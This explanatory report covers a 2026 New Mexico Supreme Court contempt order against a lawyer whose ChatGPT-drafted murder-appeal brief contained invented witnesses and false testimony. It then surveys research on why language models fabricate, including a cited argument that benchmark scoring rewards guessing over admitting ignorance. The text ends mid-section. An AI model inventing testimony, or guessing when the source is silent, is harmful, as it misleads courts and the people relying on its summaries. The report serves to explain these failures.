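# The New Mexico lawyer fined and removed from a murder appeal after ChatGPT invented witnesses

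## The murder appeal, the ChatGPT brief and the court's order

*State v. Sandoval*, a murder appeal before the New Mexico Supreme Court, drew wide attention in September 2026 because the main defense brief contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist. The defense lawyer, Stephen D. Aarons of Santa Fe, told the court that he had prepared the brief with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In a written order of September 9, the court's five justices held Aarons in contempt, ordered him to pay $5,000, and gave the appeal to a public defender.

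ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Hallucinations had appeared in American court filings for years before this case, typically as citations of court decisions that did not exist. Scarcella (2026) reported in the Reuters article *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* that dozens of lawyers had been penalized for invented citations or misquoted law. Aarons's filing appeared to Scarcella to go further because it brought made-up witness testimony into a criminal appeal. Olaque (2026), reporting for the television station KRQE in *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court*, wrote that it was the first case of this type for the New Mexico justices.

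### The killing and the trial

On April 1, 2024, someone shot and killed Sheireen Aljibury, 39, on University Avenue near Zia Middle School in Mesilla, a small town beside Las Cruces in southern New Mexico. The suspect was Oscar Renee Sandoval, the father of her children, whom some reports describe as her husband. *Oscar Rene Sandoval on trial for murdering mother of his children*, a local television report by KVIA from the time of the trial, gives the early chronology. US Marshals searched for Sandoval in and around Mesilla. The search ended in Mexico, and US officials took him back into custody. On April 16, 2024, a grand jury, a panel of citizens who decide whether the evidence justifies a criminal charge, indicted him for first-degree murder.

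Sandoval pleaded not guilty. A jury in Las Cruces convicted him after a trial before Judge Douglas R. Driggers, and he received a life sentence. A first-degree murder conviction in New Mexico means at least 30 years in prison before any chance of parole, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Army veteran found guilty in wife's 2021 strangulation*, which is about another defendant.

Sandoval was convicted between January and the first days of April 2025, although coverage of the contempt order gives two different years for the verdict. Scarcella, writing in September 2026, put the conviction and life sentence in the previous year. Cole (2026), in *Lawyer Cites ChatGPT-Invented Fake Witnesses in Murder Appeal*, an article for the technology news site 404 Media, wrote that Sandoval was found guilty "earlier this year", which would mean 2026. But the New Mexico Supreme Court's *Cases Pending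 as of December 1, 2025* (2025) lists the appeal, *State v. Sandoval* (number 40845), as opened on April 3, 2025. The local television story that Cole links to for the verdict also places the 2024 killing "last year", so it dates from 2025.

### What the appeal could decide, and on what facts

An appeal is a request for a higher court to review a judgment. The justices decide whether the trial judge got the law wrong and, if so, whether the mistake could have changed the outcome. They hear no witnesses and do not reconsider whether the defendant committed the crime.

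Most criminal appeals in New Mexico go first to an intermediate court, but appeals involving a life sentence go straight to the state Supreme Court. Justia's *Criminal Law Opinion Summaries*, a digest of court decisions, describes another murder case, *New Mexico v. Guerra*, in which the mandatory life term gave the Supreme Court exclusive jurisdiction over the direct appeal (the appeal from the conviction itself). Sandoval's appeal took the same route, so no lower appeals court would read the defense brief before the justices did. The court lists the case as a "capital appeal", but New Mexico repealed its death penalty in 2009, and Sandoval does not face execution.

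*State v. De La O*, which the court decided in July 2026, is an example of how the justices handle a murder appeal. They upheld a man's convictions for fatally shooting a police officer in Alamogordo and rejected his challenge to the jury instructions on murder. They also considered whether it mattered that the jury had heard about an outstanding warrant against him. According to New Mexico Courts' *NM Supreme Court affirms man's convictions in fatal shooting* (2026), the court thought this single mention "unlikely to have affected the verdict" because the other evidence of guilt was overwhelming.

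That last piece of reasoning depends on facts, because the justices could not tell whether the mention of the warrant mattered without weighing it against everything else the jury had heard. An inaccurate account of the testimony can therefore undermine even an appeal about points of law.

The facts in an appeal come from the trial record, the official account of what people said and filed at trial. It includes the transcript, a written version of what was said, which a court reporter types or speech-recognition software produces. An appeal is limited to this record largely for reasons of fairness. The jurors based their verdict on the evidence they were given, the trial judge made rulings on that evidence, and each side had the chance to question the other's witnesses. A justice who relied on a statement from outside the record would be judging the trial by something the jurors never heard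 and the two sides had no chance to challenge there. *New Mexico Attorney Disciplined for Improper ‘Supervision’ of Generative AI Output*, an article from NetForLawyers, a company that runs courses for lawyers, calls the trial record "the absolute universe of facts" in appellate law. A defendant who has new evidence generally has to bring it in some other proceeding.

In New Mexico, the main written argument of the side that appeals is called the brief in chief. In it, the lawyer recounts what happened at trial, then uses that account and precedents (earlier decisions that guide the court) to argue that the conviction should not stand. Statements of fact need record citations, which are references to the places in the trial record that support them. The state's lawyers respond with their own brief. Everyone who works on the appeal therefore starts from the brief in chief and can check it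 against the record.

### What was in the brief

Aarons is a private attorney with more than 40 years of experience, according to NetForLawyers. He agreed in 2025 to take the appeal and filed the brief in chief before August 2026. He later told the court that he had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials and expected a reliable summary.

It is unclear how much of the brief ChatGPT wrote. Aarons told Reuters that he had used it to summarize the trial proceedings, but the justices found that he had used it to prepare the brief in chief, and NetForLawyers also says he used it to draft the document. Besides the false testimony, the brief misdescribed two earlier court decisions, which a trial summary alone would not explain.

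The most detailed account of the errors is Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), an unsigned article on a blog about AI failures and lawsuits. It goes through the court's order point by point, and established outlets agree with it on the main facts, which makes it more reliable than an anonymous blog would normally be for statements about a named lawyer. Scarcella quotes the same phrase about "wholly fabricated witnesses" and reports the same payment. Law360, a legal news service, confirms the $5,000 fine and Aarons's admission that the brief contained AI errors in *New Mexico Atty Hit With $5K Fine For Bot-Tainted Brief*. The errors were of three kinds.

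| Kind of error | Names | What the brief contained |
|---|---|---|
| Invented witnesses | Officer Michelle Amarillo, Officer Sanchez, Manal Al-Jibury, Teresa Marquez | Testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, including a description by Marquez of the shooter's clothing and appearance |
| False testimony attributed to other people | Danny Stanton, Linda Stanton, Mariah Chavez | Danny Stanton: that the defendant had threatened him. Linda Stanton: that her husband had received threats. Chavez: the shooter's clothing and appearance |
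| Misrepresented precedents | *State v. Lopez*, *State v. Manus* | Wrong accounts of two New Mexico Supreme Court decisions |

The false testimony concerned important matters, including the shooter's clothing, which can help establish who the shooter was. The brief attributed testimony about the clothing to Marquez and Chavez, but neither had given it. The justices singled this out early, referring in August to "fictional statements that the shooter was wearing dark pants and a white shirt". The brief also cited both Linda Stanton and her husband on the threats, and her account appeared to support his. The threats were strange to include in a defense brief because they made the client look worse.

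Some of the invented names would have looked plausible to a reader who did not know the trial. Manal Al-Jibury has the victim's surname, in one of the two spellings KVIA uses, and could easily be taken for a relative. Two of the four invented witnesses were police officers, and police testimony is normal in a murder trial.

Reports disagree about whether the Stantons are real. Cole calls Danny Stanton "nonexistent" and Linda Stanton "made-up", and attributes the clothing testimony to "more AI-generated people", which would mean Mariah Chavez was invented too. But in the court's order, as Bot Mutiny describes it, the justices listed Amarillo, Sanchez, Al-Jibury and Marquez as fabricated witnesses, and listed the Stantons and Chavez separately as people to whom the brief attributed false testimony. NetForLawyers also reports that ChatGPT attributed fictional testimony to "at least one real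 witness" who had testified in Las Cruces. The Stantons and Chavez are probably real people, and the statements were false, although it remains unclear whether all three took the stand. If Danny Stanton is real, the brief to the state's highest court attributed to him an accusation against Sandoval that he had not made in his testimony.

The errors about precedent are closer to errors that courts had seen before, except that *Lopez* and *Manus* are real decisions. A reader who only confirmed that the cases existed would have found nothing wrong. The court that was going to read the brief had decided both cases.

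### From the order to show cause to the written ruling

In August 2026 the court issued an order to show cause, which required Aarons to explain how the fabricated material got into the brief and why the court should not penalize him. He acknowledged in a written response that he had used ChatGPT, and on August 21 he appeared before all five justices.

The court published video of the hearing. Aarons opened by blaming his own "stupidity" and told the justices that his error was failing to check the transcript against the summary, as Olaque reports. Many of the questions, including some from Justice C. Shannon Bacon, were about how a practicing lawyer could have missed the news about hallucinations. Near the end, Aarons said that he had told Sandoval's family about a problem with the brief but had not told Sandoval himself.

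The justices probably announced their contempt finding at the hearing or within a few days of it, and put it in writing on September 9. Scarcella gives that Wednesday as the date of the finding, but on August 26, five days after the hearing, the public radio station KANW (2026) reported that the court had "recently found" a local attorney in contempt for a brief with fabricated witnesses. The story drew on an interview with two members of the court's own committee on AI, who were unlikely to be wrong about this. Scarcella also reports that the appeal went to Kim Chavez Cook, a New Mexico public defender, on September 2, a week before the written order appointed her office.

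That document is a dispositional order, which settles the matter without a full published opinion. It is nonprecedential, so courts in later cases do not have to follow it. All five justices agreed to it: Bacon, Chief Justice Julie J. Vargas, Michael E. Vigil, David K. Thomson and Briana H. Zamora. They recorded Aarons's admissions that he had verified neither the facts nor the legal authorities before signing the brief, and that he had not told his client about the errors or the proceedings that followed.

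The justices found Aarons in direct contempt, an offense against a court that is committed in front of it and that it can punish without a separate trial. They ordered him to pay $5,000 to the state bar's Client Protection Fund within 30 days. They also referred the matter to the Disciplinary Board, which investigates New Mexico lawyers and can start proceedings affecting their licenses, and barred Aarons from appearing before the court until any board proceedings are over. They struck all the briefs in the appeal, which removes them from consideration, and appointed the Law Office of the Public Defender to represent Sandoval.

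El Imparcial's *Un abogado usó ChatGPT en una apelación por asesinato* (2026), from a Mexican newspaper, also reports the struck filings, the public defender and the disciplinary referral. The $5,000 penalty against Aarons was for contempt, and any decision about his license would come from a separate process, although NetForLawyers's headline describes him as already "disciplined". He told Reuters in a statement that he was remorseful and hoped the Board would take into account that he had made "an honest mistake". Published accounts up to October 3, 2026, report no action by the Board.

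The appeal remains undecided. The justices said they would issue a new order for briefing and expected to hear the case in their 2026-2027 term, which began in early September. Under the schedule in the New Mexico Supreme Court's *NM Supreme Court hears cases in September to begin its 2026-2027 term* (2026), the court decides cases it considers during the term by July 15, 2027. If it keeps to that schedule, Sandoval's appeal will have taken up to two years and three months from the day it opened. De La O's appeal, in which the court's list dates the first substantive filing to January 2025, took about a year and a half.

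## How a language model given a trial transcript can invent a witness

ChatGPT invented four witnesses even though it had a computer-generated transcript to work from. Researchers call a summary unfaithful when it contains something that its source does not. This is one kind of hallucination, and it can arise at several points between the trial recording and the finished text.

Published accounts leave out which version of ChatGPT Aarons used, what instructions he typed and what settings were on. According to Scarcella, Aarons made the trial summary in 2025, which suggests he used a model from that year, but he may have used a newer one for the brief. Without those details, nobody can tell which cause led to the invented witnesses, and several may have combined. The best evidence would be the saved conversation, including its instructions, files and replies, and the transcript file.

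### Errors already in the transcript

Speech-recognition software turns a recording into text by choosing the words that best match the sounds. To measure its accuracy, researchers compare the output with a correct transcript made by a person and calculate the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), D the number of deletions (missing words), I the number of insertions (words nobody spoke), and N the number of words in the correct transcript.

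*Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports an error rate of 32.44%, or about one error for every three words, for audio from body-worn cameras. The software made 84 substitutions, 46 deletions and 27 insertions against a correct transcript of 484 words. The sample is tiny, and the recordings had background noise, moving speakers and people talking over one another. A courtroom should be easier, since people there use microphones and mostly speak in turn. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts* (2026) compares software transcripts with human ones for 599 radio recordings. It supports the expectation that software handles clear, planned speech better than overlapping or telephone-quality speech.

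But clear sound does not guarantee a good transcript. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) ran fairly clear video soundtracks through seven transcription services, and the worst, Google Meet, averaged 31%. The researchers wanted error-prone subtitles to show viewers, so that figure is the bottom of the range.

None of these tests used courtroom audio, and word error rate treats all words alike. It counts a wrong surname the same as a harmless error in "the", even though a wrong surname in a murder trial transcript can produce a person who was never there. Surnames are hard for the software because it is more likely to output words that were common in its training data. Amarillo, the surname of one of the invented officers, is also a city in Texas, so software might substitute it for an unfamiliar name, though nothing published shows that this happened.

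Some newer speech-recognition programs generate text much as a language model does. During silence or noise, they can produce whole phrases that nobody spoke. These phrases are more dangerous than garbled words because they read like ordinary speech. They are also hard to detect from the word error rate, which counts an invented ten-word sentence the same as ten stray repetitions of "uh".

The software can also attribute the right words to the wrong person. In the body-camera system, one program transcribes the words, another works out which voice spoke when, and a third step matches the two by timestamp. A mistake in that step can assign one witness's answer to another, even when every word is correct. Programs that separate voices also tend to use labels such as "Speaker 3", and unless someone replaces the label with a name, the person or program summarizing the transcript has to work out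 who Speaker 3 was. Even a certified transcript may have such problems, since Cole notes that court reporters have begun submitting AI-generated errors too.

Anyone with the file that Aarons uploaded could check in minutes whether it already contained the errors by searching for "Amarillo", "Marquez" and "white shirt". But transcript errors probably do not explain most of the false testimony. A misheard surname could explain an officer with the wrong name, but it is unlikely to explain four invented people and a description of the shooter's clothing.

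### Whether the whole trial reached the model

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Developers measure this limit, called the context window, in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

If a court sits for five days and people speak for six hours a day at 130 words a minute, the transcript would contain 234,000 words, or about 1,040 pages at 225 words a page. An English word averages about one and a third tokens, so the transcript would be roughly 312,000 tokens long. Sandoval's trial may have been shorter or longer.

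*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026), a test of AI summaries of lawsuits, lists the context windows of a dozen models from 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a window of one million tokens, the largest size listed, and its GPT-5 had 400,000, so the illustrative trial would fit in either. It would not fit in the 200,000 tokens of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, or the roughly 130,000 of several smaller models that anyone can download. One million tokens is enough to hold the trial three times over, so a larger window would make little difference for a document of this length.

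Those are the limits of the models themselves. A chat product may pass the model much less text than the context window allows. The instructions, the other case materials, the earlier conversation and the reply also take up room in the window.

A file that is too long can be cut to fit, as Dou and colleagues did in their test by removing text from the end of each document until the whole set fitted. If a product did the same to the illustrative transcript to fit a 200,000-token window, it would remove more than a third of the trial, or about the last day and three-quarters. The prosecution presents its witnesses first, so much of the missing text would come from the defense case and the closing arguments. The remaining text would read normally up to where it stopped.

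A product can also keep the whole file outside the context window and fetch pieces of it. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026) distinguishes loading entire documents at the start of a conversation from loading snippets as needed, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. The software splits the file into short passages, scores each one by its similarity to the user's request, and gives the model only the best matches. The illustrative trial would split into 624 passages of 500 tokens, so a product that fetched 20 would show the model about 3% of the trial.

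Retrieval works well for a narrow question, such as what the medical examiner said about the cause of death, because the passage with the answer resembles the question. It works less well for a request to summarize all the testimony, which resembles no particular passage. The layout of trial transcripts adds to the problem. They typically name a witness when the testimony begins and then mark each exchange only "Q." and "A.", so a passage from the middle of an examination may not show who gave the answers.

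*Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) describes a similar error in medicine. It tested models on exploring databases and reporting what they found. In the hospital data, a limit on the length of query results sometimes cut off a patient's list of medications, and some models then added drugs that were not in the results, based on the diagnosis and the usual treatment combinations. A model given part of a trial transcript could complete a list of witnesses in the same way.

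OpenAI's logs or the saved conversation would settle which explanation is correct if they showed which passages the model received. An account in the brief that was accurate for the first days of trial and false for the last would suggest that the file was cut off. Errors scattered throughout would better fit retrieval, or a model that made mistakes despite having the whole transcript.

That last possibility is real. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He generated the documents from a database with fixed templates, so he knew every correct answer in advance. Some questions were traps that asked about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document lacked. Any specific answer about a nonexistent person was therefore an invention. The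 table gives the share of trap questions that some of the models got wrong, each at its most favorable settings.

| Model | 32,000 tokens of documents | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |

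The median model failed about a quarter of the traps even at the shortest length. At 200,000 tokens every model failed at least 10%, but only 11 models took that test, and the five with the lowest failure rates at 32,000 tokens were not among them. Some models' failure rates rose little as the documents grew. GLM 4.6 became far less accurate, which shows that a model can accept a long document without being able to use it reliably.

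Roig also found that a model good at finding facts could still invent them. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of questions about single documents but fabricated answers to 53% of the trap questions. A lawyer who tested such a model on a few facts he remembered from the trial would probably have been reassured by its correct answers.

Roig's trap questions closely resemble one way to use a chatbot on a transcript. A lawyer who asks what the eyewitnesses said about the shooter's clothing, when none of them described it, has unintentionally asked a trap question. A plain request for a summary doesn't depend on any such assumption about the testimony. Roig tested no ChatGPT model, and all the models he tested are now old, so his percentages can't be used as estimates for the tool that Aarons used.

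### Filling a gap one word at a time

A missing page explains why a model lacks a fact. The way the program writes helps to explain why a false one can appear in its place. For each new word (strictly, each new token) a language model calculates a probability for every possible continuation, given all the text so far, and the program then picks one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

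p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given".

Suppose a model summarizing the transcript has written "The next witness, Officer". If a page in its context window shows an Officer Ruiz taking the oath, the model gives "Ruiz" a probability close to 100%. (The name and numbers here are made up for illustration.) If that page is missing, the probability spreads across many surnames that would suit a police officer in southern New Mexico, with perhaps 3% for one and 2% for another. None is likely to be right, but the program still picks one, and it looks the same in the summary as a name copied from the transcript.

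Once the model has chosen a name, every later word depends on text that includes it. Sentences that begin with "Officer" and a surname usually describe what the officer saw or did, so the model continues with testimony. If the summary mentions the officer again, the same name is now the most probable one. One wrong name can therefore lead the model to invent a consistent witness with a role in the case.

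Much of the false material in *Sandoval* is what we would expect this process to produce. Police officers testify in nearly every murder trial, and relatives of the victim often do, which would account for a witness with the surname Al-Jibury. Dark pants and a white shirt are common clothes. Testimony about threats by the defendant is common when a man is accused of killing the mother of his children, and we wouldn't expect a model completing a typical trial to omit it because it hurts the client. The fit is suggestive but proves little, since real testimony in a murder trial is often ordinary too.

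A setting called temperature controls how random each pick is. At zero, the program always takes the most probable word, but the resulting text can still be invented. Roig compared four temperatures across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and in 48 of them a higher setting produced fewer fabrications than zero, even though people often recommend zero for factual work.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) warn against blaming invented facts too heavily on the way models write one word at a time. People also speak one word at a time, and a model writing this way can still continue "The next witness, Officer" with "whose name the transcript does not give". A full explanation has to show why models so often give a plausible name instead of admitting they don't know, and Kalai and colleagues look for the reason in how developers train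 and test them.

### Training that rewards a guess

Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. Their argument has two parts, which correspond to the two main stages of training.

In pretraining, a model learns the patterns of a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with an easier task: looking at a statement and deciding whether it is valid. A program that cannot tell true statements from plausible false ones will also produce false ones. They prove a lower limit on how often:

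err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of mistakes in the sorting task, where half the statements are valid, half are random errors, and the model's own probabilities are used to tell them apart. The term |V| / |E| is the ratio of valid responses to plausible wrong ones, and δ is the model's calibration error, meaning how far its probabilities depart from actual frequencies. Pretraining tends to keep δ small.

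For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V| / |E| is about 0.005. If a well-calibrated model misjudges 10% of birthday statements in the sorting task, the limit implies that at least 19% of its answers about birthdays will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model has to memorize birthdays because no pattern connects a person with a date.

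The name of a witness in a Las Cruces courtroom, like a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from other facts, and the training text probably does not contain it. The model can get the name only from the transcript, so if the transcript is missing the name, the model has no way to know it.

Developers then refine the model in a second stage, post-training, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors survive this stage because of how developers judge their models. Developers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine used strict right-or-wrong scoring with no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit at best. Under such rules, a model that always guesses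 outscores an otherwise identical model that admits what it does not know, so developers who choose the higher-scoring version tend to choose the one that guesses.

As a remedy they propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and charging t / (1 − t) points for a mistake. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) reduces this to p − t, so answering beats the zero points for "I don't know" exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. A threshold of 0.75 gives 3, which the 2025 paper misprints as 2.

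Suppose a model has lost the page on which a witness described the shooter, and has a 10% chance of guessing the shooter's clothes correctly. The table shows its expected score if it answers anyway, alongside cases in which it is 60% or 95% likely to be right.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
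| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Every entry in the column without a penalty is above zero. On a hundred questions like the one about clothing, the guessing model would score about ten points and make about ninety false statements. A model that said "I don't know" each time would make no false statements but would score zero.

Giving the model documents does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues accept that search and retrieval reduce hallucinations, but right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search doesn't find the answer.

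### Support for the scoring argument, and its limits

A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds an experiment with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers asked each model 4,326 short factual questions, then tested a simple safeguard: the model answered twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. GPT-5's correct answers fell from 49% to 42%, while the published scores imply that its wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. Most people would call that an improvement, but GPT-5 would score lower on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. The other three models also lost accuracy.

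When the researchers included the scoring rule in each question, the safeguard raised the scores of all four models at every penalty they tried. Without it, the models were overconfident at penalties of 3 and 9. All four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

Training experiments also suggest that language models hallucinate partly because they are rewarded for guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training models with a reward for saying "I don't know." Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

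Researchers disagree about how much such changes can achieve. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the 2025 paper, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that basic limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination and that bad scoring makes it worse. It adds that the problem grows when one language model grades another, since the training then favors answers that sound confident and fluent. For a trial summary, OpenAI's point seems more relevant, because the transcript either names a witness or does not, and a model can always report that the name is missing.

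*Innovation* (2026) points out a weakness in Kalai and Vempala's 2024 mathematical framework, on which the first part of the 2025 argument builds. The framework defines a fact as whatever the collection of documents contains, so a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper partly addresses this by including the user's prompt, so whether an answer is valid can depend on a transcript the user supplies.

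Another difficulty is that users do not normally state a penalty for wrong answers. A lawyer who types "summarize this transcript" gives no hint of how serious a false statement would be. Tests without a stated rule are closer to real use, a point conceded in the 2026 version of the argument. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses such a test for products that look things up in documents. It deducts four points for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only at 80% confidence or more, but it does not give the products this rule, because it measures how they behave as sold.

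The scoring argument also fits questions better than summaries. A model asked a question must either answer or admit ignorance, while a model writing a summary can simply leave the subject out. As far as anyone knows, nobody asked ChatGPT about an Officer Amarillo. The theory can cover longer texts by counting a response as wrong if it contains any falsehood, but none of the ten benchmarks specifically tests summarizing long documents. The habit of guessing may carry over from questions to summaries, but the experiment with short questions does not show that it does.

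Someone could test this explanation by giving the *Sandoval* transcript to the same version of ChatGPT many times, with and without an instruction to leave out anything the transcript does not support. If the invented witnesses appeared only without the instruction, a habit of guessing would be the likely cause. One repetition would prove little, because the text varies randomly from run to run. However, OpenAI may no longer offer the version Aarons used.

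### How often AI summaries contain inventions

Dou and colleagues ran the test closest to an appeal lawyer's task. They had 12 models summarize 100 lawsuits, mostly civil rights cases filed in 2025, with 20 cases at each of five lengths from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. They compared the summaries with legal experts' summaries, using a 26-item checklist that included the filing date, the parties and any settlement. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. About 67% of the details it gave matched the experts' (its precision), and it included about 55% of the details in the experts' summaries (its recall). Ten of the 12 models had precision at least ten points higher than recall, so they left out details more often than they added wrong ones.

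The remaining 33% does not measure how often the model invented details, because a partly matching detail counted as half and a true detail that the expert had left out counted against the model. The lawsuit documents were also complaints, motions and rulings, which are easier to follow than days of questions and answers.

The results for OpenAI's models are relevant because of when Aarons used ChatGPT. GPT-4.1's checklist score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 57.9 for the shortest cases to 47.3 for the longest, while GPT-5's rose slightly, from 52.6 to 55.4. Both models included more facts outside the checklist than the other models did. These made up about 18% of their summaries, compared with 11% of those by human experts. Their extra facts matched the experts' better than the other models' did, but still scored only about 17 out of 100. Extra details are useful to a lawyer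 if they are correct, but they also create more chances for error.

The best recent systems do far better on transcripts of conversation. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) reports on a competition to turn medical consultations into notes. Another language model broke each note into single claims and checked them against an accurate transcript. Hallucinated claims made up between 0.24% and 0.39% of the total for the leading smaller systems, and 0.08% for the best larger one. These systems were built for one task, and a consultation is much shorter than a trial. The model that checked the notes may also have missed some errors.

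General-purpose models also did well in *Hunt Instead of Wait*, the test with the shortened medication lists. For most of them, the share of findings that the data did not support was zero, and for the others it stayed below 5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 0.95%, with 2.86% on hospital records and zero on both company reports and the test's second set of data.

In a brief with 400 factual claims, a rate of 0.25% means one invented claim on average, and 0.95% means about four. The brief in *Sandoval* attributed false testimony to seven named people. That is many more than the medical systems' rates would predict, but not drastically more than GPT-5.2's rate would, especially since such errors cluster, with one invented witness leading to several invented statements. The number of errors alone is not enough to determine whether ChatGPT was missing part of the transcript.

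For *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarize 200 clinical trials for three audiences, producing 1,800 summaries in total. All three models failed mainly by making claims that the source did not support. Linking them to a database of medical knowledge raised the faithfulness score by only 0.013, which was too consistent a gain to be chance but too small to matter much to a reader. Williams used software to score the summaries on his own scale, so the scores can't be converted into a percentage of false claims.

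All of these models are older than the leading models of late 2026, although Aarons may well have used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5. Newer models are more capable in general, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* notes that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. None of the tests above measures how often the newest models invent testimony when they summarize a long trial.

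Progress on invented names has been uneven. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often models that write computer code refer to software packages that do not exist, an error much like inventing a witness. Five models of the 2026 generation each produced almost 40,000 outputs. Depending on the model, between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages mentioned were invented. The lowest rate was about the same as the 3.59% of the best 2024 model. The models had no document to copy the names from, which makes the task harder than summarizing a transcript. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini declined almost a third of the requests, but of the five models, it still invented the largest share of the packages it mentioned.

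## How the false testimony got past the lawyer, and how such errors are caught

Even a model that invents only a few claims per brief will put false testimony before a court unless someone removes it first. In *Sandoval*, there were five chances to catch it. Aarons could have checked the facts when ChatGPT produced the summary, while he was drafting the brief, and before he signed it. After he filed it, the state's lawyers had to read the brief to answer it, and the justices and their staff had to read it to decide the appeal. The false testimony got past Aarons all three times. Someone noticed it after the filing, before the justices ruled on the conviction.

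### Aarons's account

Aarons told Scarcella that he had made the summary when he agreed to take the appeal, and that he had not understood how far AI could "hallucinate" facts. At the August hearing, he said he had expected "a bulletproof summary" of the transcript and case materials. He did not check the summary against the transcript. Cole reports that Aarons trusted ChatGPT because he had heard of doctors using AI for medical research.

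Scarcella's wording suggests that Aarons joined the case after the trial. A lawyer who had questioned the witnesses would probably have noticed the name of an officer he had never met, but one who joins for the appeal learns who testified from documents. If he reads a false summary first, he has no memory of the trial to check it against.

The summary may also have been months old when he used it. No published account gives the date of the brief in chief, but he must have filed it in the 16 months between the opening of the appeal and the order to show cause. A lawyer who returns to a summary after a long gap can easily treat it as his own notes, although nothing published shows that this happened here.

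Drafting the brief gave him another chance to catch the false testimony, because every statement of fact in a brief needs a record citation. A lawyer who looks for the page where Officer Amarillo testified will not find one. This check fails if the lawyer copies the citations from the summary, since a language model can invent page numbers as well as names. Published accounts don't say whether the false statements in *Sandoval* had record citations. Anyone who read the brief could have seen that citations were missing, but a reader would have had to open the record to discover that they were wrong.

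Signing the brief was the lawyer's last chance to fix the errors privately. NetForLawyers points out that a lawyer who signs a brief vouches for its accuracy, whoever or whatever wrote it.

NetForLawyers also reports that Aarons said he had "recently completed" courses on AI and suggested that compulsory courses could prevent similar errors. His courses would be evidence that such training can fail if he took them before the filing, but not if he took them in response to the mistake. The article does not say when he took them or cite a source, the other accounts of the hearing do not mention any courses, and NetForLawyers itself sells courses of this kind. The word "recently" and his statement that he had not understood hallucinations, which a course on AI for lawyers would almost certainly cover, suggest but do not confirm that he took them after the filing.

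### Why people leave fluent text unchecked

The comparison with doctors is unfortunate, because doctors also accept wrong answers from AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The researchers gave half of them sound suggestions and the other half suggestions with errors planted in three of the six cases.

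The doctors given sound suggestions scored about 85%, and those whose suggestions contained planted errors scored about 73%, averaged over all six cases. Only three of the cases contained errors, so if scores on the other three were unaffected, the errors lowered scores by about 24 points in the cases where they appeared. The experiment was small, and real errors may be easier or harder to notice than planted ones. Still, the doctors knew their subject, had recent training and could have overruled the program.

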